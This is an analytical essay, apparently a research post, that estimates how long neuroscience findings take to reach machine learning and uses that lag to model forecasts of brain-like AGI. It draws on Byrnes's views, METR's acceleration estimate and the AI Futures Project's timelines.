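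If that holds more generally, agents will affect old and new findings differently. A language model's training data covers Hubel and Wiesel, hippocampal indexing and thousands of forgotten proposals, and the model can connect any of them to an engineering problem. It can use a paper published after its training only if somebody provides it. Agents might therefore revive many old findings, each of which would enter the record with a lag of thirty or fifty years. The average lag would then rise even though machine learning was making better use of neuroscience than before.

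Recent memory systems for language-model agents already draw on old theories in this way, although there is no sign that agents chose the theories. *Hippo* (2026), a method based on hippocampal replay, cites the 1995 statement of complementary learning systems theory and a 2005 theory of how the hippocampus and dopamine neurons together control what enters long-term memory. Its lag would be 31 or 21 years, depending on which theory shaped it. *ZenBrain* (2026), a seven-layer memory design, cites work as far back as a psychological model from 1968. A reference list alone can't establish influence, so neither system belongs in the table of transfers yet.

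Nobody appears to have published a case of agents turning a neuroscience paper into a machine learning algorithm that did well on an accepted benchmark. Tests of agents on brain research measure other abilities. *InquiTree* (2026) tests how well agents carry out an inquiry that follows the course of published studies, many of them from *Nature Neuroscience*. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) gives coding agents seven tasks from fly research, from tracking the animals on video to interpreting the statistics. In *Can AI Scientists Discover Neural Mechanisms?*, agents run a limited number of experiments on a simulated fly brain to work out how it produces behaviour. This last test is the closest to what a transfer needs, because an engineer can copy a mechanism, but it does not include building anything with the mechanism.

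#### Faster neuroscience

AI agents may speed up neuroscience more than they speed up its use in machine learning. *Building AI Neuroscience* (Mineault, 2026), written with the philanthropic Amaranth Foundation, describes a slow field of small university laboratories, where a postdoc or graduate student may work on one project for a decade, and proposes AI agents as a remedy. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* presented a project that searched data from millions of brain cells for clues about diseases such as Alzheimer's. The project's 1,946 agents produced leads for laboratory tests in 32 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026). The project did not show a wider gain in scientific productivity.

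The lag is measured from the publication of a finding, so time saved before publication does not shorten it. If agents finish a decade-long project in two years, the eventual algorithm arrives eight years earlier, but the lag stays the same.

#### How much faster AI research has become

The largest estimate of a general speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most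 informative.

If the speed-up applied equally to engineers' use of brain findings, a twelve-year lag would shrink to six years, or to between four and nine years across METR's range. But a laboratory that works twice as fast may put all the extra effort into methods that already work. The speed-up is also too recent to have affected the known transfers, the latest of which date from 2025.

Commentators disagree about how far the acceleration will go. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's figures for real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Turning a finding about the brain into an algorithm is more like the companies' messy work than a benchmark task, so the companies' figures are the better guide here.

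Computing power could also become the limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubling as evidence against the strongest version of this worry, since extra research labour evidently sped up progress before experiments ran short of computing power. He still considers a later shortage plausible, and notes that some algorithms show their value only at large scale. That would be a serious obstacle for brain-inspired methods, because agents could try thousands of them in small networks, but somebody would have to choose the few to test at large scale, which is expensive.

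### Whether engineers still want findings about the brain

All of these causes assume that engineers would use brain findings if the findings were easier to get. But the share of papers that try such a finding (s in the formula for the wait) may have fallen. A fall from 1% to 0.08% would have cancelled the benefit of the growth in preprints, even if the number of findings had not increased.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, made the case for falling demand in a 2022 online discussion of the NeuroAI white paper. He said that enlarging simple systems was working much better than almost all sceptics had expected, and that existing insights from neuroscience were steadily becoming less important by comparison. He added that DeepMind used to mention the brain prominently in its public statements but did so less and less, probably because neuroscience had not been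 part of its major results.

Christiano's opponent replied that several of the white paper's authors, including LeCun and Bengio, were equally credible and disagreed with Christiano. Christiano answered that a view can become less popular even if the white paper's 27 authors hold it, and that the white paper calls for reviving something that had gone out of fashion. The opponent then stressed that some of the 27 held senior posts at leading laboratories and could steer research towards the brain. That may be so, but Christiano is right about the view's popularity at the time, because Zador and colleagues describe a neglected opportunity and would not need to argue for reviving an approach that was already gaining ground.

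Christiano also pointed to a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers. About 17% thought that scale could solve practically any important problem in the field, a share he guessed had been under 5% before 2018. But about 60% still expected a substantial result from linguistics or cognitive science to inspire one of the leading systems of 2030. Demand for ideas about the mind had apparently not collapsed by 2022, although the question did not separate findings about the brain from other findings.

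His claim is about existing insights and their relative importance, which are different from the lag. If brain research kept contributing one useful idea every five years while other sources went from one a year to ten, its relative importance would fall steeply even if the lag stayed the same. He agreed that much more detailed measurements of the brain could yield a different and more useful kind of insight in the coming decades, but thought the current trend was still an important indicator. The known transfers support his view of the trend, since none of the eight later methods has become a default.

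Rich Sutton gave a reason for such a trend in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay. Researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and general methods that could use ever more computing overtook the hand-built ones. He singled out search and learning as the two such methods.

Sutton objected to building in the contents of minds, such as what people know about space or objects, and recommended building in methods that can discover such things. His lesson is often taken more broadly, as an argument against using neuroscience at all. But a finding about how the brain learns could supply such a method, and temporal difference learning, Sutton's own algorithm, grew partly out of a theory of animal conditioning. The lesson applies more strongly against findings about specific structures.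 In ARC Prize's tests of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the two-speed hierarchy added little and extra rounds of computation added a lot, much as Sutton would predict.

According to Asterisk, many people in AI had accepted the lesson by around 2020, because transformers, whose design owes little to the brain, kept improving predictably with more data and computing. Anyone with enough time and computing power then had a safe way to get a better model. A brain-inspired component had to offer a larger improvement than scaling to be worth the risk, so competitive use became harder just as first use was becoming easier.

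#### Marblestone's reply

In the Asterisk essay, the neuroscientist and AI researcher Adam Marblestone accepts this history but thinks neuroscience still has something to offer. He divides machine learning into architectures, learning rules and training signals. He thinks engineers have largely mastered the first two, but that training signals remain "deeply underexplored". Most systems learn from a few simple signals, such as whether they predicted the next word correctly. Marblestone has argued since 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised signals, which train different areas at different times.

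He builds on Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex and hippocampus, and a mostly innate steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem rewards an animal for intermediate steps such as play and exploration, because survival itself would come too late to teach it anything. But the steering subsystem also has to react to things that no innate circuit can represent. For example, a person feels shame after making a mistake in front of a scientist whose work they admire. Byrnes suggests that some learned circuits are trained to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. As they learn to predict its reactions in more situations, they connect learned concepts with innate responses.

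Marblestone cites several findings in support:

- A 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Evolution would need such variety there if these areas hold many innate rules, whereas a general learning system could be more uniform.
- Fruit flies have about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the centre where the fly learns associations.
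- In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older bird. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals.

The songbird result is the most useful to an engineer because it describes a reward that the brain computes by comparing a sound with a memory. All three results show that biological training signals are varied, which most neuroscientists would accept, but none shows that an artificial system would learn better with such signals, and demand depends on that claim. Marblestone himself says that Byrnes's theory is far from confirmed in its details, that testing it would probably take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years, and that it may have little relevance if language models prove sufficient. He also co-wrote the white paper and runs an organisation that has launched a brain-mapping project, so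 his optimism is not independent evidence for the white paper's optimism.

His argument does imply that a short lag would be most likely for a new training signal. It can be added to an existing transformer without new hardware or a new architecture, so it would avoid the hardware lottery. It would also be compatible with the bitter lesson, because it gives a general learner an objective without building in the content. But the proposal is ten years old, and no algorithm that draws on it is known to have matched the best alternatives, so its lag to competitive use is already ten years and still growing.

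Zador and colleagues answer the same doubts by arguing that AI researchers want machines that can do what people and animals do. Engineers often say that nobody builds better planes by studying birds. Zador and colleagues reply that planes are not meant to do what birds do, and that someone who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would be wise to watch birds closely. Their argument was more convincing in 2022, when their white paper could list reasoning and common sense among the weaknesses of language models. Models have since improved greatly at mathematics and programming without any known help from new brain research. The argument is still reasonable for robots, which have to move and handle objects in an unpredictable world.

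The measured lag can stay short even if demand falls. If most engineers stop looking to the brain, the few who continue will tend to be specialists who follow neuroscience closely and try new findings at once. The lag to first use would then be short, even though hardly anyone else would adopt the results. The known transfers since 2000 roughly fit this pattern.

### Shorter lags and better timing

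A finding can also be adopted soon after its discovery because it came at a convenient time. Suppose engineers always need d years to make a finding competitive once they have everything else they need, and that the necessary computing, data and training methods become available in year R. For a finding published in year F,

lag to competitive use = max(d, R − F)

If d is ten years and R is 2012, a finding from 1962 has a lag of fifty years, one from 1992 has a lag of twenty, and one from 2005 has a lag of ten. The lag falls by four fifths even though engineers have not become quicker, because d stays the same.

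To test whether engineers have become quicker, one can also measure the lag from the arrival of the last tool they needed. The table does this for the successes that are easiest to date.

| Method and task | Finding | Last missing tool | Success | Years since finding | Years since tool |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Convolutional networks, digits | 1962 | Backpropagation, 1986 | 1989 | 27 | 3 |
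| Convolutional networks, photographs | 1962 | ImageNet's labelled images, 2009 | 2012 | 50 | 3 |
| Response normalisation, photographs | 1992 | ImageNet's labelled images, 2009 | 2012 | 20 | 3 |
| HippoRAG, questions about documents | 1986 | Large language models, 2020 | 2025 | 39 | 5 |

In these cases, machine learning use came 20 to 50 years after the finding but only 3 to 5 years after the tool. Le Cun and colleagues took as long to use backpropagation in the 1980s as Krizhevsky and colleagues took to use ImageNet. This suggests that engineers were already quick before 2000 once they had the tools, and that the long lags came from waiting for computing, data and training methods.

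The evidence is thin, though. The two successes from 2012 came from the same network, so the table has only three independent events. Hindsight could also bias the choice of the last missing tool, because it is tempting to pick whatever arrived shortly before the success. Fast graphics processors that were easy to program date from about 2007, and counting from them instead of ImageNet would lengthen the gap from three years to five.

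Findings from the deep-learning era offer a cleaner test, because fast chips, large data sets and backpropagation were already available to anyone who wanted to use them. If lacking those tools was the only obstacle, such findings should reach competitive use within a few years. The random wiring of the fly's odour circuit was reported in 2013 and led to an algorithm four years later, but thirteen years after the report, that algorithm has still not matched the best alternatives on an accepted benchmark.

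## Using the lag in a forecast of brain-like AGI

Suppose that brain-like AGI depends on one finding about the brain that nobody has made yet. Its arrival year is then

arrival = today + years to the discovery + lag + years of engineering

If the discovery comes ten years after 2026 and engineering adds two years to the lag, a 20-year lag puts brain-like AGI in 2058 and a 5-year lag puts it in 2043.

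The lag should run only to first use, because engineering starts once somebody has written down an algorithm. The lag to competitive use, which was 20 to 39 years in the later known cases, already includes some of that engineering, so adding two years for engineering would count some of it twice.

A forecast also needs to measure the lag from the same event that it counts as the discovery. Suppose an experimenter maps a brain circuit in 2030 and a theorist works out in 2040 what it computes. If the map counts as the discovery, the wait for the discovery is ten years shorter and the lag is ten years longer than if the theory does, but the arrival year is the same. Adding a lag measured from experiments to the 2040 date would count the ten years of theorising twice.

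### If the finding is already in print

If brain-like AGI needs a finding from 2010, a 20-year lag would mean an algorithm in 2030 and a working system in 2032. With a 5-year lag, the system should have appeared in 2017. It didn't, so the forecaster has to estimate how much longer a finding will go unused in machine learning when it has already gone unused for 16 years.

The answer depends on how lags vary. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 40 years, a finding still unused after 16 years will be taken up 12 years later on average, and the system arrives in 2040. If engineers are equally likely to take up an unused finding in any year, its age doesn't affect the remaining lag. With an average lag of 20 years, the expected remaining lag is still 20 years, and the system arrives in 2048.

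A short lag also makes it less likely that the missing finding is already in print. Suppose a forecaster starts out thinking it equally likely that the finding appeared in 2010 and that it is still ten years away. If the yearly chance of use is constant, a finding has a 45% chance of remaining unused for 16 years when the average lag is 20 years, and a 4% chance when it is 5 years. Since nobody has used the finding yet, the probability that it is already in print falls from 50% to 31% with the long lag, and to 4% with the short one. The average arrival year is then 2055 with the long lag and 2043 with the short one. The date moves forward by 12 years, less than the 15-year difference between the lags, because faster use leaves fewer unused findings in the literature.

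Brain-like AGI may not depend on any missing neuroscience finding. *Brains and backprop*, a 2018 essay, asks whether human-level AI requires entirely new learning algorithms or mainly improvements to existing ones, and proposes finding out whether the brain learns by backpropagation as a test. If it does, evolution and engineers have reached the same solution, and a forecast need not allow time for discovering the learning rule or bringing it into machine learning. If the brain could have used backpropagation but uses something else, there is probably a better algorithm still to be found. The test is less decisive than it looks because, as two commenters pointed out, the brain might follow the same mathematical principle by another method, or owe its abilities to innate ways of representing the world.

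In the same discussion, Paul Christiano thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, software and data of 2017, could get close to that year's best results in three years. If he was right, a lack of tools had mostly limited progress, and a forecast based on the lag between brain findings and their use in machine learning would give too late a date.

### If the design needs several findings

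A complete design probably draws on more than one finding, and it has to wait for the last of them:

arrival = latest of (year of each finding + its lag) + years of engineering

If brain-like AGI needs several findings, a forecast based on the average lag is too optimistic, because the slowest finding determines the date. If lags are spread evenly over 0 to 40 years, the slowest of *n* findings published together takes 40 × *n*/(*n* + 1) years on average. That is 20 years for one finding, 30 for three and 36 for nine. The forecast therefore depends on the longest lags, which are the hardest to estimate from a short record.

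However, this calculation assumes that engineers came across each finding by chance. A team with eight of nine pieces would know roughly what was missing and could look for it. Nobody was searching for hippocampal indexing during most of the 38 years before HippoRAG.

### What a falling lag does to the flow of ideas

The lag also affects how many findings reach machine learning each year, though only while it is changing. Suppose neuroscientists publish usable findings at a steady rate r, and engineers adopt all of them in order of publication. If the findings adopted at time t have a lag of L(t), they date from t − L(t). By then engineers have adopted everything published up to that date, so the number adopted per year is

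adoption rate = r × (1 − L′(t))

where L′(t) is the yearly change in the lag. If the lag is steady, L′ is zero and adoptions arrive at rate r, whether the lag is 5 years or 50. If the lag falls by half a year every year, L′ is −0.5 and adoptions rise by half.

For example, suppose neuroscience produces ten findings a year and the lag falls from 20 years to 5 at this pace. The fall takes 30 years, during which engineers adopt 450 findings instead of 300. The extra 150 are a fifteen-year backlog that engineers would otherwise not yet have adopted. Once the lag settles at 5 years, adoptions return to ten a year, so a forecaster who assumed the faster rate was permanent would expect too many new ideas afterwards.

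The formula uses the lag of the findings adopted in a given year. If instead the findings *published* each year have a lag half a year shorter than those of the year before, each year's findings reach engineers six months after the previous year's, and the flow doubles. The backlog is the same size, but engineers clear it in 15 years instead of 30.

In the known cases, the median lag to first use was 16 years for those before 2000 and 12 years for those since, and the average dates of first use in the two groups are about 40 years apart. Even if that fall is real, the lag shrank by only a tenth of a year per year, which would have raised the flow of neuroscience discoveries into machine learning by about 10%. Growth in neuroscience could easily have had a larger effect.

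### Byrnes's forecast

Steven Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he allows that it could come earlier or later than that. By superintelligence he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He gave this range in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) and added it to *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* in January 2026. Counted from 2026, the range is 2031 to 2051.

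He divides the work into three parts. The first, covered in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, is understanding the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, well enough to build an AGI. That might take 5, 20 or 100 years. The second is the steering subsystem. An AGI might need only a few of its innate drives, such as curiosity and a tendency to pay attention to human language. A competent researcher might therefore succeed after a couple of tries, but the task might also prove very hard. The third is building, debugging and training the system, for which he allows the couple of years used in the sum above.

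He supports the overall range mostly with comparisons. Language models went from nonexistence in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, so a great deal can happen in five years. Their developers also had to build huge data centres and train many experts, and a new approach could use both immediately. He does not think 2050 is far enough away to rule out the delay lasting until then. He doubts that anyone will succeed in under five years, given where researchers are now.

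Byrnes thinks that once a brain-like system does anything that looks relevant to AGI, superintelligence will follow within two years and take at most 30 more person-years of research, possibly none. A single training run might even reach both milestones. He contrasts the 30 person-years with the millions in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models cross the same gap. He also guesses that a human-level system could train on hardware comparable to one gaming graphics card, and that training might take only weeks on a few chips more powerful than that.

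His view has changed little since. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he addressed the objection that language models have needed a long series of algorithmic improvements. He argued that, to the extent this is true, it results from their dependence on data and computing, and would not apply to a brain-like system. In *My AGI safety research*, published on 4 December, Byrnes (2026) restated with "minor updates" his belief that human intelligence rests on a fairly uniform learning algorithm, centred on the cortex, that is more powerful than language models.

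### Where an argument replaces the lag

Byrnes's forecast has no separate term for the historical lag. He argues that a correct and complete theory of the cortex could be turned into a simulation that sees, talks and reasons as people do. On this view, the theory would already be almost an algorithm, so the lag from discovery to first use would be close to zero.

Past theories give this mixed support. The Boltzmann machine followed Hopfield's mathematical theory within three years. David Heeger also published his theory of normalisation as an equation, but it took 17 years to reach a learning network. Heeger's equation described only one operation, though, and a full theory of the cortex would attract far more attention.

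Byrnes relies on what he calls the "neuroscience overhang" to fill in the many details that such a theory would leave open. Once researchers understand the broad design of the brain, they will have some 100,000 papers describing its workings in minute detail. Whenever a system fails, they can look up how the brain handles the same problem. For example, one study divided the cortex into 180 areas. If that arrangement matters, engineers can "crib the answers" from the literature instead of reinventing it.

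Long lags in the past do not refute this, because Byrnes needs only a short delay after the breakthrough that makes a finding useful. A 1990 finding that engineers first use in 2040 has a lag of fifty years, even if they adopt it within months of that breakthrough. In the successes that can be dated this way, three to five years passed between the arrival of the last missing tool and competitive use. That is much shorter than the full lags, but in each case engineers were adding only one or two borrowed parts to a system they already understood.

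The argument also requires the brain's learning algorithm to be simple, and Byrnes gives several reasons to think it is. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to list the settings of trillions of synapses. Most of an adult brain's complexity must therefore come from learning, just as a trained network is far more complex than its training procedure. A general learning algorithm also has to exploit very broad regularities, such as the fact that patterns recur and things are made of other things. Byrnes also finds it hard to imagine how an intricate collection of special-purpose tricks could have let people invent quantum mechanics, for which evolution can't have prepared them.

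These are good reasons to expect the algorithm to be much simpler than an adult brain, but weaker reasons to expect anyone to find it soon. Byrnes himself notes that dozens of theories of the cortex's six layers contradict one another, and that decades of work and billions of dollars have not produced a working account. Simplicity could shorten the engineering and the lag from discovery to use without making the discovery happen any sooner.

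The early end of his range depends heavily on this argument. It is five years, and subtracting two for engineering leaves three for both the discovery and the lag. Only two of the thirteen known transfers had a lag that short. The late end fits the historical record more easily, because it leaves 23 years for the discovery and the lag. The median lag, corrected for recent findings that are still unused, is 17 years, which would leave six for the discovery.

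### Whether past lags apply to a whole design

All the recent transfers added a component or a borrowed structure to machine learning, such as a penalty on changing weights or a way of indexing documents. A brain-like AGI would replace the whole learning system, and the record has no close precedent for that. The nearest is perhaps the perceptron, which Rosenblatt intended as both a model of the brain and a machine. It appeared nine years after Hebb's theory, but networks that learn by changing their connection strengths took another 54 years to become the default.

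A whole design could be slower, because it may do nothing impressive until every part is in place. It could also be faster, because its parts would be designed to work together, whereas a new component has to improve a network that people have already tuned without it.

The first reply under *Foom & Doom 1* argues for slower progress. Language models also have a simple core, which the commenter thinks a 30-page guide could explain, yet they took many years of research to reach their present level, and the brain looks more complicated. The commenter expects early brain-like systems to be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much computing as a human lifetime of learning to match top experts. The commenter also expects developers to combine these systems with language models, and progress to be fairly gradual. The reply calls it possible but unlikely that the neuroscience literature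 will make everything work at once, especially before AI can automate AI research.

In his post, Byrnes challenges anyone who expects gradual progress to name the bottleneck that would cause it. The commenter who replied names the efficiency of the algorithm. He or she defines strongly superhuman ability as three standard deviations above the best person, and expects each tenfold increase in computing to add about 1.2 standard deviations around the level of top experts. Going from the best person to strongly superhuman ability would then take about 300 times more computing. The commenter accepts that existing data centres could supply some of that quickly, so this bottleneck might last months or years, but hardly decades. The disagreement therefore matters a great deal for safety but much less for predicting the year brain-like AGI arrives.

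The financial incentive has also grown. A company that found a better learning algorithm today could make billions, whereas nobody stood to make that much from a theory of the hippocampus in 1986. This incentive should shorten the search for useful papers once engineers believe that a brain-like design will work, but it may do little before then. Byrnes expects any rival to language models to struggle for attention and money until it can do something that language models can't.

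A large reward also doesn't guarantee a quick discovery. Byrnes gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that was still open in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover, and that a fairly simple core of intelligence could likewise take people a while to find.

### If other AI arrives first

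In the newest forecasts, very capable AI is only a year or two away. In their November 2026 update for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, Lifland and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, likewise reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

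The AI Futures Project used several methods. A straight-line projection of AI's skill at choosing research directions gives July or September 2027. An exponential projection based on staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's main model gives a median of February 2027 when limited to runs that match the recent 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. The group based the 1.7 figure on METR's estimate for one company, and that estimate was also the largest single influence on the forecasts, so the methods are not fully independent.

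Such forecasts can also change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly. At that time, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up as large as the one the group inferred in November was less than 4%.

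The general record suggests that forecasters have tended to give dates that were too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but what they expected within six months generally happened within six to 18 months. This is a good reason to take early dates seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about brain research, which depends partly on experiments with living animals.

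If AI researchers arrive at the start of 2028 and do all the remaining work ten times faster, shortening the lag from 20 years to 5 would bring brain-like AGI forward by 18 months instead of 15 years. In the original example with a lag of 20 years, 30 of the 32 years of work would remain in 2028. That work would take three years, so brain-like AGI would arrive in 2031 instead of 2058. With a lag of 5 years, it would arrive in 2029 instead of 2043.

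Byrnes does not expect this. He thinks language models will never reach superintelligence and will help find the new approach only as earlier research tools did. He says he is not sure he cares if he is wrong about their role in research, because his work concerns the dangers that follow the discovery, whoever makes it. Their role matters a lot to a forecaster, however. A superhuman AI researcher built on language models would show that they are much more than a tool, so the end of 2027 will be a fairly clear test of the two views.

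Another possibility is that AI with no particular resemblance to the brain becomes superintelligent and people lose interest in building a brain-like version. The sum would then give a date for something that never happens. The brain-like route is one of several to powerful AI, so a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive should use the earliest date among them.

### Turning the lag into a range

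The lag for a single finding is far more uncertain than the median lag. The thirteen known transfers give a corrected median of 17 years and, allowing only for chance, the true median has about an 80% probability of lying between roughly 12 and 23 years. Individual lags vary so much that the equivalent range for a single finding is 5 to 54 years, assuming the logarithms of the lags follow a bell curve. Even a perfect measurement of the median would therefore hardly narrow a forecast that depends on one finding.

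The spread can be carried into the forecast by hand. Divide the possible lags into three equally likely groups and take the middle of each, which gives about 7, 17 and 41 years. Do the same for the wait until the discovery, for which 5, 10 and 20 years will serve as an illustration. With two years of engineering, the nine combinations are equally likely if the two waits are independent:

| Years to discovery | Lag of 7 years | Lag of 17 years | Lag of 41 years |
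|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 2040 | 2050 | 2074 |
| 10 | 2045 | 2055 | 2079 |
| 20 | 2055 | 2065 | 2089 |

The median of the nine dates is 2055. With a fixed lag of 17 years, the dates would run from 2050 to 2065. Uncertainty about the lag widens the range to 2040–2089, so a forecaster who uses only the typical lag will be much too confident. If the lag has halved since these cases, the average date falls from 2061 to about 2050, but the dates still span more than thirty years.

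A forecaster can account for Byrnes's argument by adding a second set of dates. With a lag of zero, the three waits give 2033, 2038 and 2048. A forecaster who thinks the argument has an even chance of being right should give half the weight to these dates and half to those in the table. The median then moves to 2048, and the chance of arrival by 2051, the end of Byrnes's range, rises from a third to two thirds. Averaging the lags of zero and 17 years would hide the disagreement, because it gives a lag of eight and a half years, which neither view predicts.

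A forecaster can account for AI researchers in the same way, but has to decide which steps they speed up. If every step goes ten times faster from 2028, the nine dates in the table narrow to 2029–2034. If AI speeds up only the lag and the engineering, because the discovery depends on slow animal experiments, the dates run from 2032 to 2050. Almost all of that spread comes from the wait for the discovery, which past lags can't help estimate.
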